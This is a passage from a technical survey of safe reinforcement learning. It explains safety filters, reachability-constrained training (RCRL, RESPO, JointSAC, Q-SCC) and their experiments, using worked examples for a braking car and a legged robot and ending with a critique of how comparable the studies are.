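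Jitter can also occur when the estimate is not conservative. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a task policy trained without regard to safety keeps trying to leave the set, causing erratic interventions at the boundary. A car whose task policy steers towards a side wall would swerve back and forth even if the set were exact. The observer can distinguish the two causes by checking how much room was left at each takeover. At 160 m and 20 m/s the car could still stop with 120 m to spare, so that takeover was unnecessary. If the estimate leaves out the goal, the recovery policy turns the agent back every time it gets close, and the task stalls without any failure.

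### Changing the action as little as possible

A gentler filter looks for the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that } a \text{ is allowed in } s.$$

With the rule $v^2 \le 2.5d$, this filter brakes steadily at 1.25 m/s². The smooth ride makes the conservative error harder to notice than with switching, and the only sign is that the car is slow. With $v^2 \le 15d$, staying inside the set would require braking at 7.5 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. From $d = 27$ m on, 1.7 seconds before the crash, the filter finds no allowed action. Every step where this happens is therefore worth logging, even if no failure follows.

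This filter can stall a task even when the estimate is exact. If the goal is behind an obstacle and the policy always heads straight for the goal, the closest safe action may be to stop in front of the obstacle and stay there.

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a well-known filter of this kind, the *implicit safe set algorithm*. It does not learn its set from data. Instead, a designer writes down a *safety index* φ that is zero or less inside the set. For collision avoidance, the index combines the distance to the obstacle with the speed at which that distance shrinks. The simplest version for the car is

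$$\phi = kv - d.$$

An action is allowed if the next state satisfies

$$\phi\big(f(s,a)\big) \le \max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0\}.$$

If the current state is in the set, the next state must be too. Otherwise, the index must fall by at least η per step until the agent is back in the set.

The designer has to choose $k$ so that an allowed action always exists. Keeping φ at zero from 20 m/s requires braking at $20/k$ m/s², so if the brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², $k$ must be at least 4 seconds. The car must then stay 80 m away at 20 m/s, twice its braking distance, and 20 m away at 5 m/s, eight times its braking distance. The algorithm also works with other functions of the distance, and $v/\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{d}$ would give the exact boundary, but to choose it the designer would have to know that braking distance grows with the square of speed.

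The algorithm needs a black-box simulator because it has to evaluate $f(s,a)$ for several actions from the same state, and the agent can take only one of them in the real environment. The algorithm tries these actions in the simulator, which can be a digital twin or a learned dynamics network, searching outwards from the proposed action for the boundary of the set of allowed actions.

The first version assumed time steps of almost zero length. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the guarantee to longer steps, for deterministic robots that avoid collisions on a flat surface and have known limits on acceleration and turning rate. In Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward that leading safe learning methods earned.

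If a learned network replaces the simulator, the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) uses a Gaussian process as the model and proves that if a state is in the set, the next state is also in the set with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee covers a single step. With δ = 0.001 and independent errors, the agent would stay in the set for 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

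A filter also affects what the policy learns. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) describes the implicit safe set filter as part of the environment during training. Because the filter corrects unsafe actions, a policy trained this way can keep proposing them without penalty, and it may fail if the filter is later removed.

### A filter that looks half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, from October 2026, replaces the hand-designed index with a critic that predicts whether a walking robot will fall within the next $H$ steps. The filter averages the safety scores from five networks, giving more weight to the lowest scores. At each step, it allows the safety score to fall by at most half of its excess over 0.5, so a score of 0.9 can drop no lower than 0.7 in one step.

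The filter approximates the effect of the action on the score by a straight line with slope $w$. This makes the smallest sufficient correction easy to calculate:

$$u^\star = u_0 + \frac{\max\{c - w^\top u_0,\,0\}}{\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\; w.$$

Here $u_0$ is the proposed action, $c$ is the value that $w^\top u$ must reach, σ is the disagreement among the networks, and λ is 1,000. The correction moves the action in the direction that raises the score fastest. Greater disagreement shrinks the correction, which is questionable because the networks tend to disagree in unfamiliar states. With λ = 1,000, though, the shrinkage matters only where the slope is close to zero. During training, an extra loss term penalises the policy for proposing actions that the filter must change.

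The main version of the critic scores state-action pairs and needs no model. Another version scores states and uses the simulator's equations to predict the next state. The main version performed better under pushes and on rough ground, where those equations no longer matched the robot's movements. In one run, the state-based version predicted a sharp drop in safety that did not occur, and the filter corrected actions unnecessarily.

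The experiments used a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. The table compares the critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, under random pushes. The error rates cover only the last five steps of each episode.

| Terrain and method | Average warning before a fall | Unsafe, predicted safe | Safe, predicted unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, receding-horizon critic | 30.0 steps | 8.0% | 7.4% |
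| Flat, SafeFall | 12.1 steps | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Rough, receding-horizon critic | 24.8 steps | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| Rough, SafeFall | 16.8 steps | 24.8% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for SafeFall. It missed fewer falls but raised four to five times as many false alarms. Warning time alone is a poor measure, because a critic that classified every state as unsafe would give the longest warning. The paper reports that a horizon of 25 steps worked best, but its list of settings gives 5. The average warning of 30 steps is longer than either horizon, so some alarms came in states that were labeled safe in training. This may be because 80% of each training batch came from the store of unsafe examples, which inflates predictions of danger. The paper also lists accuracies of 55% to 62%, although the error rates in the table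 imply more than 70%.

The robot completed more episodes when the learner used the filter than when the same learner used no filter or a learned barrier function that looks one step ahead. SafeFall's predictor did about as well as the filter under noisy actions but worse under pushes. A horizon of 50 steps tended to do worse than one of 25, because the critic became harder to train and intervened too often.

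### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

An algorithm can build the safe set into the training objective instead of correcting a policy from outside. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that hand-designed indices give sets that are too small. They also note that learning the safety value alone produces a policy that always takes the safest action, which is necessary only at the boundary. Their method, RCRL, trains a single policy that maximises reward in the largest safe set and keeps the worst future margin as high as possible outside it.

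Let $G^\pi(s)$ be the smallest margin that policy π will meet from state $s$. RCRL requires it to be zero or more at every starting state in the largest safe set. The algorithm does not know that set in advance, so it trains the policy to maximise

$$V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,G^\pi(s),$$

where a second network outputs a weight λ(s) for each state, as in Ma's Feasible Actor-Critic. In doomed states the weight rises to a fixed cap, and the policy all but ignores reward there. The weight network learns more slowly than the policy. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues explain that it therefore captures the overall trend during training, including whether some earlier policy could keep the state safe.

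Yu and colleagues prove that RCRL converges to a locally optimal policy. If the starting states cover the largest safe set, any policy that meets the constraint keeps the system safe when it starts anywhere in that set. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics. RCRL handled Safety Gym tasks with fixed hazards and obstacles.

The worst margin is a weak training signal once a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a point must stay between positions −5 and 5 and can accelerate by at most 0.5. At position 4.5, moving outwards at speed 1, it needs a distance of 1 to stop, so it will leave the permitted range. Even at maximum acceleration back, it spends 2.8 seconds outside. With a violation signal of 1 outside the range and 0 inside, returning after 2.8 seconds and staying outside forever have the same worst value, so RCRL does not rank returning above staying outside.

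### RESPO

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) address this problem with RESPO in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained RESPO and RCRL on a task like the one above, and only RESPO returned to the safe set. The task used a 0-or-1 cost, which suits RESPO. A graded margin would at least encourage RCRL to stay close to the permitted range.

RESPO learns a *reachability estimate* $p(s)$, the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint from $s$ under the safest policy. The training target is

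$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ violates the constraint}],\ \gamma\,p(s')\big\}.$$

This is a discounted failure critic, so a certain violation $T$ steps away gives $p = \gamma^T$. RESPO uses the estimate as a weight instead of comparing it with a threshold. The policy maximises

$$\big(1-p(s)\big)\,V(s) - \big[\lambda\,(1-p(s)) + p(s)\big]\,V_c(s),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $V_c$ is the expected discounted cost, and λ is a single adjustable number. Dividing by $1-p$ shows that cost counts $\lambda + p/(1-p)$ times as much as reward. The extra term is 0 in a safe state and 4.5 for the doomed car at 30 m and 20 m/s, whose $p$ is 0.818. It goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. A doomed state far from failure has a small $p$, so there the policy still pursues reward and only λ restrains it.

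Inside the safe set, RESPO requires the expected cumulative cost $V_c(s)$ to be zero. Costs are never negative, so this holds exactly when the policy never violates the constraint from $s$. Because the limit is fixed at zero, the user does not have to choose one. During training, the Lagrange multiplier λ rises as long as the policy still incurs any cost from states in the safe set.

Outside the set, the policy minimises $V_c$, which depends on both the size and duration of violations. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system the best policy returns to the safe set whenever some policy can, provided that γ is close enough to 1. Suppose returning incurs a cost of 1 per step for five steps, while staying outside incurs 0.1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 4.1 and 1.0, so the agent stays outside. At γ = 0.99 they are 4.9 and 10, so it returns. The result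 applies to violations that an agent can recover from, such as speeding. A car that is certain to crash cannot return to the set, but it can still learn to brake under the same objective if the cost grows with the speed of impact.

The reward and cost critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then the reachability estimate, and finally λ. If the estimate learned too fast, it would reflect the current policy's risk instead of the safest policy's. If it learned too slowly, λ would grow so large in the meantime that the policy could no longer learn to earn reward. Making the estimate learn ten times faster or slower cut the reward by about half, and making it learn a hundred times faster or slower reduced the reward to almost nothing, while violations generally stayed the same or fell.

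The proof that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy assumes finitely many states and actions. It also requires each learning rate to become negligible compared with the next faster one, but the rates in the experiments differed by constant factors of 2 to 3.3. For safety to take priority over reward, λ may have to be very large. The paper's bound is about 2.3 million when rewards are at most 1 per step, costs are 0 or 1, outcomes are deterministic, episodes last 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99.

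### What RESPO's experiments found

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six continuous tasks with up to 76 observed variables, using five training runs of 9 million steps per task. They compared it with RCRL, six other safe learning methods and an unconstrained learner. RESPO balanced reward and safety best overall. On a simulated running robot that was not allowed to run backwards past a line, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods. On a task where a point had to press buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL got slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

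Two further comparisons, which tested the components separately, suggest that both are necessary. RCRL still had very high costs when it kept its worst-margin objective but used RESPO's reachability estimate. A standard penalty method with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

In another task, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The constraints, in order of priority, were to avoid the walls, keep the drones more than 0.5 m apart, and keep them within 0.8 m of each other. RESPO used a separate reachability estimate for each of the first two constraints and never hit a wall, although it briefly broke both distance constraints. The competing methods hit the wall, but their objectives could not express these priorities.

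A false-safe error in RESPO makes $p$ too low, so the policy pursues reward in a dangerous state. This error shows up as violations in episodes that began with $p$ near 0. A false-unsafe error makes the policy ignore reward in a safe state, so the agent stops making progress on the task, with $p$ high but no violations. Ganai and colleagues argue that training corrects this second error, because the policy minimises cost in such a state until it has no violations, and the targets for $p$ then fall. This correction works only if the agent keeps visiting these states, but a filter would keep the agent out of them.

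### Learning task and safety values together

RESPO keeps separate values for reward and cost. In October 2026, Rao and colleagues combined them in a single value that a safety critic limits from above. Leaving out the disturbances that their method also handles, the update for a state-action pair is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\Big\{\,r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\ Y(s,a)\Big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $g$ is the safety margin and $Y$ is Fisac's discounted safety value for the current policy. Rewards are never negative. If $Y$ is clearly negative for an action that leads to failure, the inner minimum keeps that action's value below zero however much reward it promises. Safe actions have values of zero or more, so the agent prefers them without a filter.

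The limit can also distort choices between safe actions. A safe action with a margin of 1 m could never be worth much more than 1, even if it led to a reward of 100. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a constant $K$. Their theory requires

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has in the largest safe set. With γ = 0.99, $R_{\max} = 1$ and δ = 0.1, this is 1,010. Such large factors can make training unstable, so in practice the user has to tune $K$.

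The convergence proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and disturbances. It also assumes that every action leading out of the largest safe set has a clearly negative safety value. This second assumption excludes the false-safe errors that discounting causes. For example, at γ = 0.99, a car that brakes fully from 38 m at 20 m/s wrongly gets a positive value.

The experiments are continuous and use neural networks. Rao and colleagues tested their version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks with disturbances that learned to work against the robot. Each entry below gives average reward and cost over five training runs with 300 test episodes each:

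| Task | JointSAC | Switching filter | PPO with a cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 999, 0.00 | 1,000, 0.00 | 506, 0.60 |
| Hopping robot | 3,267, 0.03 | 1,170, 0.00 | 1,074, 0.97 |
| Walking robot | 2,870, 0.00 | 973, 0.00 | 3,963, 0.25 |
| Walking robot, speed limit | 1,842, 0.01 | 547, 0.35 | 1,583, 1.56 |
| Running robot, speed limit | 1,783, 0.00 | 986, 0.01 | 2,214, 153 |

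JointSAC earned more reward than the switching filter on every task except the pendulum, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. This is good evidence that joint training can avoid much of the reward loss caused by a filter. The main results include only reward and cost, so they don't show how much of that loss came from jitter. The cost of 153 in the last row has a standard deviation of 341 across five runs, so nearly all of it must come from a single run.

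### Separate controllers for safety and performance

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, November 2026) again uses two controllers but trains them together. At each step, a regular controller chooses an action $u$ to minimise the average task cost, and an emergency controller chooses a second action $v$ to keep the agent safe. The emergency controller maximises the long-run survival factor per step, the same kind of eigenvalue that EigenSafe learns, on the assumption that the regular controller will choose the most dangerous action available.

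The score's training target is 0 if the next state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the next state's score under the best emergency action and the worst regular action, divided by a fixed reference score. The regular controller learns more slowly, from transitions weighted by how well the agent survives after them. The method is model-free, but someone has to tell the agent which observed states are safe.

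Lin and colleagues compared their method, Q-SCC, with RESPO and RCRL in two small environments, using 100 random seeds for each. One was a 5-by-5 grid with three hazardous cells. The other was a simplified Safety Gymnasium task in which a car drives to a goal, with 169 safe states and one unsafe state. In both, the emergency controller chose between "Normal" and "Shield". Shield blocks every move into a hazard, but in the grid it also lowers the chance of moving in the intended direction from 70% to 60%. After training, Q-SCC had a violation probability of exactly zero and usually reached the goal. RESPO and RCRL reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

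All three methods could choose Shield, so the comparison shows that Q-SCC learned to use it and the others often did not. It provides little evidence about how well the methods estimate safe sets, because Shield is available everywhere. Failure is therefore avoidable from every state, and the safety scores only have to rank actions by the risk of the next step. The car task also violates one of the assumptions behind the convergence proof, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

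### How far the results can be compared

The studies measure different things under different conditions:

| Method | Test | Main measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit safe set algorithm | Safety Gym, with simulator queries | Violations and reward | Other safe learning methods |
| RESPO | Six continuous tasks | Reward and total cost | RCRL and six others |
| JointSAC | 11 continuous tasks with disturbances | Reward and total cost | Switching filter and three others |
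| Receding-horizon critic | Simulated four-legged robot | Falls and warning time | PPO, a barrier function, SafeFall |
| Q-SCC | 23 and 170 states | Chance of a violation within 60 decisions | RESPO and RCRL |

Ganai et al. and Lin et al. both report results for "CarGoal", but one version of the task has 72 continuous observations and the other has 170 states with ready-made manoeuvres. RESPO's violations in the small version therefore do not contradict its good results in the large one. Rao et al. did not include RESPO in their comparison, so JointSAC's near-zero costs do not show that it is safer than RESPO.

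The results also depend on the baselines' settings. RCRL did well in its own paper and poorly in both later papers, which adapted it to their own tasks. Ganai and colleagues ran Ma's Feasible Actor-Critic with a cost limit of zero, although it was designed for a positive limit, so its low reward is weak evidence of how the original method performs. Some other baselines had a positive limit and their costs settled near it, as intended, which makes them look unsafe next to a method that aims for zero.

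To compare the estimates themselves, a study would need to change only the critic and keep the task, the filter and the recovery policy fixed. The comparison with SafeFall comes closest, because it includes a test that trains the same learner with each predictor in turn. In the other studies, a better result may come from the training objective, the backup behaviour or the penalty weight rather than from a more accurate estimated set.
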